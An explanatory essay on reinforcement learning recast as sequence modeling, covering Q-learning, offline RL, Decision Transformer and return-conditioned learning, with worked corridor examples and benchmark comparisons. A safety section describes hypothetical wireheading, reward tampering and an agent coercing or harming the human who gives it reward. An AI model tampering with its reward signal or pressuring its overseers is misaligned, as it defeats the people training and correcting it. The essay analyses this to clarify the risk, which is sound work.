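# Reinforcement learning as sequence modeling: transformer agents from Decision Transformer to language-model agents

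## What a reward maximizer is, and what a sequence model is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score, the reward. The program tries different actions, and a learning rule makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups instead built agents by training a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on recordings of people or earlier agents at work. The transformer learned to predict the next action in the recording. At run time, such an agent predicts an action and carries it out. *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces much of this work to two systems, Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer.

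The change matters for AI safety as well as engineering, because much of the thinking about the risks of advanced AI started from the picture of a machine that seeks reward. If capable agents only predict what a recorded agent would have done next, that picture may no longer fit. Or the pursuit of reward may still enter elsewhere, for example through the choice of recordings. Judging this requires a fairly exact understanding of both kinds of system.

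### A robot in a corridor

In this example, a robot moves left or right along a corridor of four squares, numbered 0 to 3. It starts on square 1. Reaching the parcel desk on square 3 earns 10 points, and reaching square 0 earns 2. Either one ends the episode. Every move subtracts 1 point.

The square under the robot is the *state*, the move is the *action*, and the points that follow a move are the *reward*. A *trajectory* is the record of one episode in order: square 1, right, −1; square 2, right, +9. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards, here 8. The *return-to-go* is the sum still to come, so 8 at the start and 9 from square 2. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective of reinforcement learning in one line. Without the discount factor, which makes later rewards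 count for less and which so short a corridor can do without, it reads

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average return over the trajectories $\tau$ that the policy $\pi$ produces, and $H$ is the last step.

The *value* of a state is the average return that a given policy will collect from there. If the robot flips a coin on square 1 and always goes right on square 2, square 2 is worth 9 and square 1 is worth 4.5, the average of 1 (left) and 8 (right). If the robot always goes right on square 1 too, square 1 is worth 8, so a state's value depends on the policy. The *Q-value* is the expected return from taking a particular action first and then following the policy. On square 1, left has a Q-value of 1 and right has a Q-value of 8.

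### Two ways of using reward

Q-learning estimates the Q-values and leaves the policy implicit: in each state, take the action with the highest estimate. The learning rule moves each estimate towards a target,

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Start with a table of zeros and, for simplicity, jump all the way to the target each time. When the robot first steps from square 2 to the desk it receives 9, and the entry for "right on square 2" becomes 9. The next time it moves from square 1 to square 2, the target is −1 + 9 = 8, even though the robot has not yet reached the desk in that episode. News of the reward travels backwards, one step per update. This is *dynamic programming*: computing the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. For larger problems a neural network replaces the table. Silver's *Tutorial* on deep reinforcement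 learning, from 2016, describes a network for Atari games that takes the last four screen frames as raw pixels and outputs a Q-value for each of 18 joystick and button positions.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They run the current policy, compute the return-to-go $R_t$ after each action, subtract a baseline $b$, and change the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+\alpha\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,(R_t-b)$$

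where $\alpha$ is the step size. For the coin-flipping robot a sensible baseline is its average, 4.5. An episode that goes right scores 8, which is 3.5 above the baseline, and the update raises the probability of going right. An episode that goes left scores 3.5 below it, and the update lowers the probability of going left. After enough episodes the coin nearly always comes up "right".

After training, a Q-learning agent compares predictions of reward every time it acts. A policy-gradient network instead outputs action probabilities. Reward shaped its weights during training, but the finished network can run without a reward signal. It may still contain some internal prediction of reward, but the update rule doesn't guarantee that.

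### The expectation of the late 2010s

In the second half of the 2010s, some leading researchers expected this kind of training, applied to deep neural networks, to produce general AI. Silver, then at Google DeepMind, wrote on a slide that "RL + DL = general intelligence", where RL supplies the objective and DL (deep learning) the mechanism. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, called reinforcement learning the most promising framework for controlling generally intelligent agents. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, wrote that one can phrase essentially all economically valuable computer tasks as reinforcement learning problems.

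This expectation shaped arguments about risk, because people pictured such an agent as pursuing reward by whatever means work. Everitt and Hutter imagine a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but they argue that a sufficiently intelligent one will modify its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward, which is known as *wireheading*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) extends the worry to cases where a human gives the reward, since the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. These arguments were mostly about future systems. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) grants that the agents of its day mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, and proposes designs that would remove the incentive.

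### Learning from recordings alone

The policy-gradient method above needs fresh episodes from the current policy after every change. Q-learning can in principle learn from old records, but it too usually gathers new experience during training. Letting a half-trained policy act is slow on real machines and unacceptable when treating hospital patients, although plenty of treatment records exist. *Offline reinforcement learning* has the same objective, but the algorithm must produce the best policy it can from a fixed set of recorded steps, without further interaction.

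*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) describes two ways to do better than the recordings. One is filtering good behaviour from bad, which is hard when a good result may have been luck. The other is *stitching*, which combines good parts of different trajectories into a better one. Suppose the corridor dataset holds only two recordings. In recording A, the robot starts on square 1, goes right, turns back and ends on square 0, for a return of −1. In recording B, it starts on square 2 and goes right to the desk, for a return of 9. Neither recording leads from square 1 to the desk, but Q-learning still finds the route. It learns from recording B that "right on square 2" is worth 9. Recording A contains the move from square 1 to square 2, so the target for that move is 8.

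The problem comes from the max. Suppose square 2 also has a staircase that the robot never takes in any recording. A Q-network still estimates a value for the stairs by extrapolating from the actions it has data on. Say it estimates 30, when in fact the robot would fall and lose 20 points. The max picks the 30, the target for going right on square 1 becomes 29, and the error spreads backwards along the same path as the useful information did. Random errors do not cancel out, because the max tends to select estimates that are too high. Online learners have this upward bias too, but an online robot would sooner or later take the stairs, lose 20 points and lower the estimate. Offline, that correction never comes, as *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out, and the smoothness of neural networks can make things worse, since raising the estimates of neighbouring actions may raise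 the inflated one further.

*SMAC* (2026) still describes value-estimation errors as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome. According to the paper, most remedies keep the policy close to the recorded actions, restrict which actions may enter the target, or lower the value estimates for unseen actions. Each of these limits the maximization that the method is meant to perform.

### Copying instead of valuing

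*Behaviour cloning* avoids the problem by estimating no values. It is ordinary supervised learning that raises the probability of the recorded action in each recorded state, without using reward. Trained on recordings A and B, a clone that sees only the current square goes left or right with equal probability on squares 1 and 2, because the recordings contain both actions equally often on each square. Its average return from square 1 is about 2.7, compared with 8 for the stitched route. *Filtered behaviour cloning* discards poor trajectories before training. Here it would keep only recording B, so it would learn to go right on square 2 but learn nothing about square 1.

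Cloning can go wrong even when every recorded action is the best one possible. Levine and colleagues cite an earlier result that if the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$. One mistake can lead to a state the demonstrator never visited, where the clone has nothing to copy and may keep failing until the episode ends. If somebody also labels the correct action in the states the clone reaches, the bound shrinks to $H\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two bounds are roughly 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring a constant.

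### Sequence models

A *sequence model* is a network that predicts the next token from the tokens before it. A *token* is one discrete unit: a piece of text, a button press, or a number rounded into a bin. The model assigns a probability to a whole sequence by multiplying its step-by-step predictions,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and training raises the probability of each token that in fact came next.

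Nearly all the models in question are transformers, and the core of a transformer is *self-attention*. The network computes three vectors for each position in the sequence, a query, a key and a value (an unfortunate word here, since it has nothing to do with expected return). It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum of the value vectors. With the vectors stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ for the length of a key, Hu and colleagues give this as

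$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A *causal mask* blocks the scores for later positions, so each prediction uses only earlier tokens. Training runs over a whole recorded sequence at once, so without the mask the network could read the token it should predict. In use, the model outputs a token, appends it to the sequence, and runs again on the longer sequence.

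A trajectory can be written as a sequence of tokens: square 1, right, square 2, left, and so on. Predicting the action tokens is then behaviour cloning, except that the network sees the whole history. Seeing the history can improve the network's predictions but make it a worse agent. In recordings A and B, the action after "square 1, right, square 2" is always left, because only recording A begins that way. A transformer that fits these data perfectly will therefore start on square 1, replay recording A to the end, and collect −1, less than the 2.7 collected by the clone without the history. Next-token prediction favours whatever the data contain in the given context, whether or not it leads to a high return. Developers can add rewards or returns to the sequence as further tokens, and Decision Transformer does this so that it can be prompted for a high return, but the training still only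 fits the recorded data.

### Three claims inside one phrase

When people call a system a reward maximizer, they may be making any of three claims:

- The training claim: its developers used reward to train it.
- The planning claim: the network represents reward, or some other goal, and plans for it.
- The behaviour claim: it acts roughly as a maximizer would.

The corridor example shows that these claims are distinct. If a small network is trained by policy gradient until it always goes right, the training claim holds, but the network may have learned only "go right". In that case, it will walk away from the desk if the desk is moved to square 0. A clone of a demonstrator who always goes right earns 8 from square 1, as much as any maximizer could, although its training used no reward. A handwritten search program that compares routes using the map and the scoring rules meets the planning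 claim but not the training claim, because it plans for reward without having learned anything.

Much of the older literature ran the claims together, often by definition. The "RL agent" of Everitt and Hutter chooses the action

$$a'=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r$$

where $B$ stands for the agent's own probabilities for states and rewards. That is the planning claim as a formula. Their wireheading argument is quite convincing for an agent that satisfies it, but it does not tell us whether training a network on reward produces such an agent. Leike and colleagues take that step when they write that to understand the reward function is to know what the agent is optimizing for.

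Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* objects to the step and also states a demanding form of the behaviour claim. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward, whether or not it explicitly represents reward. Ordinary episodes cannot reveal this, because a robot that heads for the parcel desk and a robot that heads for points take the same path. Telling them apart requires a situation where the task and the reward call for different actions, like the grid world in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration in which an agent that steps on one special tile can replace every later reward with a number around 10<sup>16</sup>.

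The term *reward maximizer* best fits the version of the planning claim in which reward itself is the goal. A reward maximizer picks actions because it predicts that they will bring the most reward. A network that plans its way to the desk but has no representation of points is not a reward maximizer. It might still be dangerous if the desk is a bad thing to pursue regardless of the consequences, but it would have no reason to step on the tile.

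### Where selection for high reward can occur

A model trained only to fit recorded behavior will not score well unless something has selected for high scores. In an agent that works by prediction, this selection can happen in four places.

The first is the data. Developers may keep only the best trajectories, or the demonstrators may be agents already trained by reinforcement learning to perform well. If every recording in the corridor shows a robot going to the desk, plain copying earns 8 because the maximizing happened when the data was produced or selected.

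A sequence model trained on both good and bad play learns to continue either, and the prompt influences which one it continues. The cue can be a requested return or a sample of expert play.

A system that searches at decision time generates several possible continuations, scores each by its predicted reward, and acts on the one with the highest score. The network is still a predictor, but the network and search together plan by comparing the expected rewards of actions.

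The last case is repeated training, in which the developers let the model act, keep or give more weight to the episodes that scored well, train on those, and start over. One round is filtered behaviour cloning. Over many rounds, the model comes to train on its own successes, and the procedure becomes similar to the policy-gradient method that trained the coin-flipping robot.

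## Decision Transformer: acting by asking for a high return

The idea of getting good behaviour by requesting it is two years older than Decision Transformer and began with small, non-transformer networks. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed swapping the roles of action and reward. Whereas a Q-network estimates the return that an action will bring, Schmidhuber's network takes a command such as "get so much reward within so much time" as input and outputs an action.

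The training examples come from hindsight, since whatever an agent did demonstrates one way of getting the reward it got. In Recording A from the corridor, the robot turns back before the desk. This is a poor delivery, but it demonstrates how to score −1 in three moves, and its first two moves demonstrate how to score −2 in two. Every pair of start and end times yields an example, so a run of 1,000 steps contains roughly half a million. To get good behaviour, the user commands a high return. Schmidhuber suggests, among other things, asking for twice the best total so far and relying on the network to generalize.

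### Reward as a command

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. In a small problem, counting is enough to answer a command:

$$B(a\mid s,R,h)=\frac{N_a(s,R,h)}{N(s,R,h)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded segments that start in state $s$, last $h$ steps and bring a total reward of $R$, and $N_a$ is the number of those that begin with action $a$. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the counting and can also respond to commands that match no recorded segment.

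This formula doesn't itself favour high returns, so Srivastava and colleagues add that preference in the training loop. Their agent starts with random episodes and trains only on the best ones it has collected so far. It is then given a target return between the average of the top episodes and one standard deviation above that average. The agent acts on this command, the new episodes join the collection, and the cycle repeats. Each training step is plain supervised learning, but the agent is steered towards higher reward by the choice of episodes, the choice of target returns and the repetition of the cycle.

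Over 20 runs per task, the upside-down agent did about as well as a deep Q-network at a simulated moon landing, but worse than a policy-gradient method. It clearly beat both at dodging fireballs in the game Doom, but was slow and sometimes failed at balancing a double pendulum. When all reward was withheld until the last step of each episode, the standard methods became unstable or failed, while the upside-down agent kept much of its performance. When a trained moon-landing agent was given a range of commands, including low ones, the correlation between requested and achieved return was about 0.98.

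Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same method at about the same time, and their derivation shows where the maximizing sits. They look for the behaviour with the highest expected return that stays within a fixed distance of the behaviour in the data. With $p_\mu$ for the data, $Z$ for the return of a trajectory $\tau$, and $\beta$ for a constant that depends on the permitted distance, the solution splits into two parts:

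$$p^*(\tau\mid Z)\propto p_\mu(\tau\mid Z),\qquad p^*(Z)\propto p_\mu(Z)\,e^{Z/\beta}$$

On the left, the behaviour that goes with a given return stays as it was in the data, so supervised learning can fit it. On the right, high returns are requested more often, and all the improvement comes from this change. If $\beta$ is 2, requests for a return of 8 become about 55 times more frequent relative to requests for a return of 0.

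In practice, Kumar and colleagues got much better results by conditioning on the *advantage* instead of the return. The advantage is how much better an action turned out than the estimated value of the state, so this method needs a value function again. They also tested both versions offline, on a million steps recorded from one half-trained policy. The advantage version beat the policy that had produced the data, while the return version did about as well as behaviour cloning.

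### The sequence and the training loss

*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a tutorial, observes that upside-down reinforcement learning has had most of its success offline and in combination with transformers. The system that made the combination is Decision Transformer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, dropped the loop in which the agent gathers its own episodes. They train once, on a fixed dataset, and write each trajectory as a series of triples, one for each time step,

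$$\tau=\big(\hat R_t,\,s_t,\,a_t\big)_{t=1}^{T}$$

where $\hat R_t$ is the return-to-go at step $t$. They put the return-to-go in the sequence instead of the reward because the action should depend on what is still to come. A list of past rewards would tell the network how well the episode has gone, but nothing about how well it should go from here.

Each time step contributes three tokens, and the network takes the last $K$ steps as input, or $3K$ tokens. These are tokens in a loose sense, because the numbers aren't rounded into bins. A learned linear layer turns each return, state or action into a fixed-length vector, though screen images go through a small convolutional network instead. Another learned vector marks the time step. The transformer is tiny by the standards of language models, with three layers for the simulated robots and six for Atari.

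The network predicts $a_t$ from the output at the position of $s_t$, where the causal mask hides $a_t$ itself and everything after it. For a choice among buttons the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid \hat R_{\le t},\,s_{\le t},\,a_{<t})$$

with the sums running over the steps in the window, and for continuous actions such as joint forces it is the squared error. Chen and colleagues also tried making the network predict the states and the returns, and found no improvement. The standard Decision Transformer is therefore less of a sequence model than its name suggests. It is behaviour cloning with two extra inputs, the history and the return, and reward enters the training only as a label on what happened.

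### A three-step episode

To use a Decision Transformer, the developer first sets a target return, because the environment does not supply one. The network predicts an action from the target and the first state, and the program carries it out. The program then lowers the target by the reward it received, appends the new target and the new state to the sequence, and runs the network again.

Suppose the dataset holds thousands of episodes in which robots wander through the corridor at random. The developer places a robot on square 2, right next to the parcel desk, and asks for 7. A well-trained Decision Transformer should produce this:

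| Step | Return-to-go | Square | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | left | −1 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | right | −1 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | right | +9 |

Subtracting a reward of −1 raises the target by 1, and after the last step the remaining target is 0. The robot takes the detour because only one route from square 2 brings exactly 7, and every recorded robot that scored 7 from there took that route. The robot goes left on its first visit to square 2 and right on its second, because the return-to-go has changed from 7 to 9. If the developer had asked for 9 at the start, the same network would have sent the robot straight to the desk.

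A reward maximizer in the same position would go straight to the desk whatever return the developer requested. Decision Transformer produces the requested return as far as it can, so it scores high only when the requested return is high. Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range and found that requested and achieved returns correlated strongly on every task they plotted and matched almost perfectly on Pong and two of the simulated robots.

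Someone has to know which return to request. No route from square 2 scores 8, let alone 50. For a request that high, both counts in the counting formula would be zero, and the network's action depends on how it happens to generalize.

The method has one clear advantage over offline Q-learning: it never chooses actions by comparing value estimates, so an inflated estimate, like the 30 points for the untried staircase, cannot mislead the robot. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this is why it works without the usual offline remedies, such as lowering the estimates for unseen actions. Their account of the mechanism seems right to me, though a target far outside the data can still cause the network to produce behaviour that was never recorded.

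### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues used a toy problem to illustrate that the method can improve on its data. On a fixed graph of 20 nodes, they recorded 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, none of them by an agent trying to reach the goal. Each step spent away from the goal node earns a reward of −1, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps left, and the shortest path has the highest return.

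Here the network does learn to predict the return-to-go as well as the action, which avoids the problem of choosing a target. At each node, the model predicts the probability of each remaining path length $k$ under a random walk. The program multiplies this probability by a handwritten weight that favors short paths, $(T+1-k)^{10}$ with $T=10$, samples a length in proportion to the result, and has the model predict an action to match that length.

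Suppose the model assigns a probability of 2% to a 3-step path and 20% to a 6-step path. The preference favours the 3-step path by a factor of $(8/5)^{10}$, or about 110. Multiplying the preference by the model's probabilities makes the 3-step path about 11 times as likely as the 6-step one. A 1-step path from a node with no direct link to the goal remains unlikely, because the model gives it a probability close to zero.

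The generated paths were nearly as short as possible. Most match part of a recorded walk, but 15.8% appear nowhere in the data, so the model must have combined pieces of recorded walks to make them. It did this without dynamic programming, on a small graph with deterministic moves.

The program in this demonstration is closer to a reward maximizer than the benchmark agents are, because it predicts which returns are achievable, strongly favors the high ones, and then picks an action. Chen and colleagues used this preference only here, and chose the target return by hand in the benchmark experiments.

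### Atari

The Atari data came from a deep Q-network that had played 50 million steps while it was learning. Chen and colleagues used 1% of those steps, or 500,000, on four games. The main comparison is with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline method that keeps its value estimates low by design. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100. The Decision Transformer and cloning scores are averages of three training runs.

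| Game | Decision Transformer | Same, one step of context | Cloning, all data | Cloning, top 10% | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 | 138.9 | 28.5 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 13.6 | 17.3 | 6.6 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 | 2.5 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

On Qbert, CQL scored nearly seven times as high as Decision Transformer. Decision Transformer's lead on Breakout is uncertain because its three runs varied a lot (the paper reports a spread of 97.5), and on Seaquest all the agents scored close to random play. Overall, Decision Transformer seems to have been roughly level with CQL on three games and far behind on Qbert.

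More surprisingly, the agents in the column for one step of context do much worse than the full Decision Transformer on three of the four games. They see only the current return-to-go and the current state, but that state already includes several stacked screen frames, so in principle they have what they need to play. The cloning agents in the next column use the same network with the full history of 30 or 50 steps but no requested return, and they beat the one-step agents on every game. On Atari, then, the history contributed more than the return did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history lets the network work out which policy produced the actions so far. This would make sense for recordings from a single agent at all stages of its training, since a stretch of skilled play predicts more of the same.

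Decision Transformer also reports that on Seaquest the model could be asked for, and achieve, returns higher than any in the dataset. This extrapolation is in some doubt because the reported scores may be on different scales. The paper gives its Seaquest target of 1,450 as about five times the best return in the dataset, which puts that best return near 290. Yet plain cloning, which receives no target, averages 969 raw points on the same game. A difference in scale, perhaps because Atari training data often stores clipped rewards, is a more likely explanation than a clone more than tripling the best recorded score.

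### Simulated robots, and a disputed baseline

Chen and colleagues tested Decision Transformer on D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. They used three robots that learn to run or hop, each with three datasets. The "medium" dataset comes from one policy at about a third of expert level, "medium-replay" contains everything an agent did on its way to that level, and "medium-expert" combines equal amounts of medium and expert data. On a scale where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over the nine combinations of robot and dataset, and CQL averaged 63.9.

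Chen and colleagues copied the CQL scores from the original CQL paper. The concurrent paper that introduced Trajectory Transformer, *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021), listed the same 74.7 for Decision Transformer but 77.6 for CQL. Averages over the three robots show where the two versions part:

| Dataset | Decision Transformer | Cloning | CQL, as in Chen and colleagues | CQL, as in the Trajectory Transformer paper |
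|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 100.8 | 58.7 | 90.7 | 101.9 |
| Medium | 61.4 | 61.4 | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| Medium-replay | 62.0 | 22.9 | 40.5 | 72.6 |
| All nine | 74.7 | 47.7 | 63.9 | 77.6 |

Most of the gap comes from the replay data, where the baseline score for one hopping robot rises from 48.6 to 95.0. The older scores probably come from an earlier release of the datasets. Against the higher baseline, Decision Transformer narrowly loses instead of clearly winning. Coming so close without any value estimates was still impressive, but the claim that it exceeded the best offline methods on these robots depends on which baseline scores are used.

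The comparison with cloning does not have this problem, and I find it more informative. On the medium data the two methods are tied, even though Decision Transformer was given expert-level target returns on two of the three robots and half that on the third. Those recordings come from a single policy, so they contain hardly any better behaviour to imitate. Kumar and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2019 with their half-trained policy. On the two mixed datasets, which contain both good and bad episodes, requesting a high return adds about 40 points.

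### The key and the door

Key-to-Door tests whether a method can connect an action with a reward that comes much later. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and ends in a room with a door. Reaching the door brings a reward only if the agent picked up the key. The data come from random behaviour, which succeeds 3.1% of the time.

With 10,000 random trajectories, Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of episodes, compared with 13.3% for CQL. With 1,000, it still succeeded in 71.8%. Q-learning has to propagate the reward backwards one step at a time, through a long stretch in which nothing relevant happens. In Decision Transformer's training data, every step of a successful episode has the label "success", including the step where the agent picks up the key.

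For the same reason, delaying the reward does Decision Transformer little harm. In another test on the hopping robot, Chen and colleagues gave the whole return at the last step. On the medium-expert data, CQL's score dropped from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's went from 107.6 to 107.3.

They also trained a variant on Key-to-Door that predicts the return as well as the action. Its estimate of success changes as the episode unfolds, and its attention concentrates on the moments when the agent picks up the key or reaches the door. So a transformer like this can represent expected reward quite well. But the variant does not use that estimate to compare actions, and the standard version isn't trained to make one.

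Another number from this experiment deserves as much attention as the 94.6%. Plain cloning of only the successful random episodes reached 95.1%.

### Is it just filtered cloning?

Chen and colleagues raised this question themselves. They ranked the episodes in each dataset by return, kept the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the time steps, and cloned those without any return input. On the medium and medium-replay data, this time with a fourth robot, a reaching arm, cloning the top 10% gave an average score of 56.7, while cloning everything gave 39.5. They report an average of 56.1 for Decision Transformer, but its eight individual scores average 54.9, so the printed figure may be an error.

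When data were plentiful, imitating only the tenth with the highest returns worked at least as well as return conditioning. This suggests that the requested return acts as a filter, with training fitting the whole range of recorded behaviour and the target then selecting the part associated with high returns.

The Atari results show the advantage of training on all the episodes and selecting for high return only afterward. A tenth of the Atari data is only 50,000 steps, and agents trained to imitate just the highest-return tenth scored 28.5 on Breakout, against 267.5 for Decision Transformer. The network evidently learns a good deal from mediocre episodes about how the game looks and responds, even if they aren't worth imitating.

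Chen and colleagues also argue for their method on the grounds that one can find the best percentage for cloning only by trying several agents in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. This is true, but the target return needs outside knowledge too. They based it on an expert's score, and for one robot they used half that score because it worked better.

This evidence suggests that Decision Transformer selects for high reward mostly through its prompt, and it can select only from behavior in its training data. In the Atari and robot experiments, much of that behavior came from agents that conventional reinforcement learning had already trained to score well. Later work found a smaller role for both the transformer and the requested return. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) matched the performance of such models with a two-layer feedforward network. *Waypoint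 Transformer* (2023) lists the inability to combine parts of poor trajectories into a better one among the method's unresolved problems, and *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines why the method fails when chance affects the outcome.

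## When conditioning on a high return fails to maximize it

Decision Transformer learns which actions came before high returns in the recordings, which may not be the actions that bring high returns. The two can differ when a good result was luck, or when the best route combines parts of several recordings. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much they can differ. The first part of the analysis assumes unlimited data and a network that fits the data perfectly, so longer training would not fix the failures it finds. This part also applies to upside-down reinforcement learning and to the feedforward networks of Emmons and colleagues.

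### How a request changes the recorded policy

Write $\mu(a\mid s)$ for the recorded policy and $f(s)$ for the return that the developer requests in state $s$. A perfectly trained network outputs $P_\mu(a\mid s,f(s))$: among the recorded agents that stood in $s$ and went on to collect exactly $f(s)$, the share that chose action $a$. Bayes' rule turns this into

$$\pi_f(a\mid s)=\mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\mu(f(s)\mid s,a)}{P_\mu(f(s)\mid s)}$$

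The first factor is how often the demonstrator chose the action. The fraction is how often the requested return followed that action, divided by how often it followed overall. If the return followed the action twice as often as it did on average, the action's probability doubles. An action the demonstrator never took keeps a probability of zero.

Q-learning ranks actions by their average return, which does not appear in this formula. Conditioning on a return raises an action's probability only if the action makes that particular return more likely. This difference matters little in a deterministic environment, but it can matter a great deal when outcomes depend on chance.

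### A lottery ticket and two slot machines

Suppose a robot can take a sure 0.9 points or buy a lottery ticket that pays 1 point with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. The dataset has 1,000 episodes, half with each choice. About 50 of them end with 1 point, and in all 50 the robot bought the ticket. A request for 1 therefore gives

$$\pi(\text{sure})=0.5\cdot\frac{0}{0.05}=0,\qquad \pi(\text{ticket})=0.5\cdot\frac{0.1}{0.05}=1$$

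The robot always buys the ticket and earns 0.1 on average. Plain behaviour cloning, with no request at all, would have earned 0.5.

Requesting a return of 0.9 solves this problem, since every robot that got 0.9 took the sure reward. But the developer has to know that 0.9 is the best achievable average, even though the data includes higher returns.

In the other example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, no requested return makes the robot always choose the better of two slot machines. The good machine gives 1 point 90% of the time and the bad one 10% of the time, but the demonstrator played the good machine in only 10% of episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes, 100 used the good machine and about 90 of those won. The other 900 used the bad machine, and about 90 of those won too. Since the winning episodes are split evenly, a robot asked for 1 point picks each machine half the time. It earns 0.5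 points on average, which is more than the demonstrator's 0.18 but well below the 0.9 from always playing the good machine. The only other return in the data is 0, and a robot asked for 0 picks the good machine only about 1% of the time.

Filtered behaviour cloning does no better here, because half of the winning episodes used the bad machine. Filtering again on fresh episodes would help, but offline learning can't collect any. Q-learning averages the outcomes of each machine, estimates their values as 0.9 and 0.1, and picks the good one.

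The same failure occurs in real games. *You Can't Count on Luck* attributes it to trajectories that reached a high return only by chance. In Connect Four, a very quick win depends on the opponent failing to block, so conditioning on a quick win can produce moves that a competent opponent would punish.

### When a request succeeds

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a positive result. The agent gets close to the requested return under three conditions:

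- The environment is nearly deterministic. Each action has a usual reward and a usual next state, and departs from them with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- The data contain the requested return. From the starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes bring exactly that return.
- The target is consistent. After a reward of $r$, the remaining request goes down by $r$, as in Decision Transformer.

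For an episode of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall then satisfies

$$f(s_1)-J(\pi_f)\;\le\;\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

The proof multiplies the reweighted action probabilities along an episode. With no randomness and a consistent target, the top of the fraction at one step equals the bottom of the fraction at the next, because subtracting a known reward from both the return and the request leaves the same event. Everything in between cancels, and what remains is

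$$P(a_1,\dots,a_H)=\prod_{t}\mu(a_t\mid s_t)\cdot\frac{\mathbb{1}[\text{return}=f(s_1)]}{P_\mu(f(s_1)\mid s_1)}$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the actions bring exactly the requested return and 0 otherwise. In other words, the agent acts like the demonstrator on those occasions when the demonstrator got that return.

This also explains why the conditions are needed. If the program changed the target return without regard to the rewards received, the terms would not cancel, and the agent could begin one kind of episode and continue with another. If no recorded episode had the requested return, the formula would divide by zero. And if the environment is random, some of the recorded episodes with that return reached it by luck rather than because of the actions taken.

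The bound on the shortfall grows with $\epsilon/\alpha$, the chance that a move goes wrong divided by the share of recorded episodes that reached the requested return. In a 10-step task where one move in 10,000 goes wrong, the bound is 0.04 points if half of the episodes reached that return. If only one in 1,000 did, the bound is about 10, the maximum score, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is also uninformative for the lottery ticket, where $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, because it comes to 2.2 and the loss cannot exceed 1.

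Even where it applies, the theorem promises only the requested return, so the developer still has to know the best one beforehand.

### Why the agent cannot stitch

The corridor has no randomness, yet return conditioning fails there too. Labelled with returns-to-go, recording A (from square 1 to square 2 and back out at square 0) and recording B (from square 2 to the parcel desk) contain four examples:

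| Square | Return-to-go | Action | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | right | A |
| 2 | 0 | left | A |
| 1 | 1 | left | A |
| 2 | 9 | right | B |

The best route from square 1 returns 8, but no example on that square is labeled 8. If the developer requests −1, the robot goes right, loses a point, and reaches square 2 with a target of 0, so it goes back. If the developer requests 1, the robot immediately goes left and collects 1. The data includes the useful example, which is labeled 9 on square 2, but a consistently updated target reaches 9 there only if it starts at 8.

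A transformer that sees the whole history does even worse, because after the move to square 2 it replays recording A whatever the target. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw this effect in a simulation of a point moving around a wall towards a goal. Some recordings went from the start through a crossing point, and others went from the side through the same point to the goal. A feedforward network with a return input combined them almost as well as dynamic programming did, but Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added recordings that left the start in the wrong direction, the feedforward network failed too. It had apparently combined the original recordings only because it copied the most common move by default, and that move led to the crossing.

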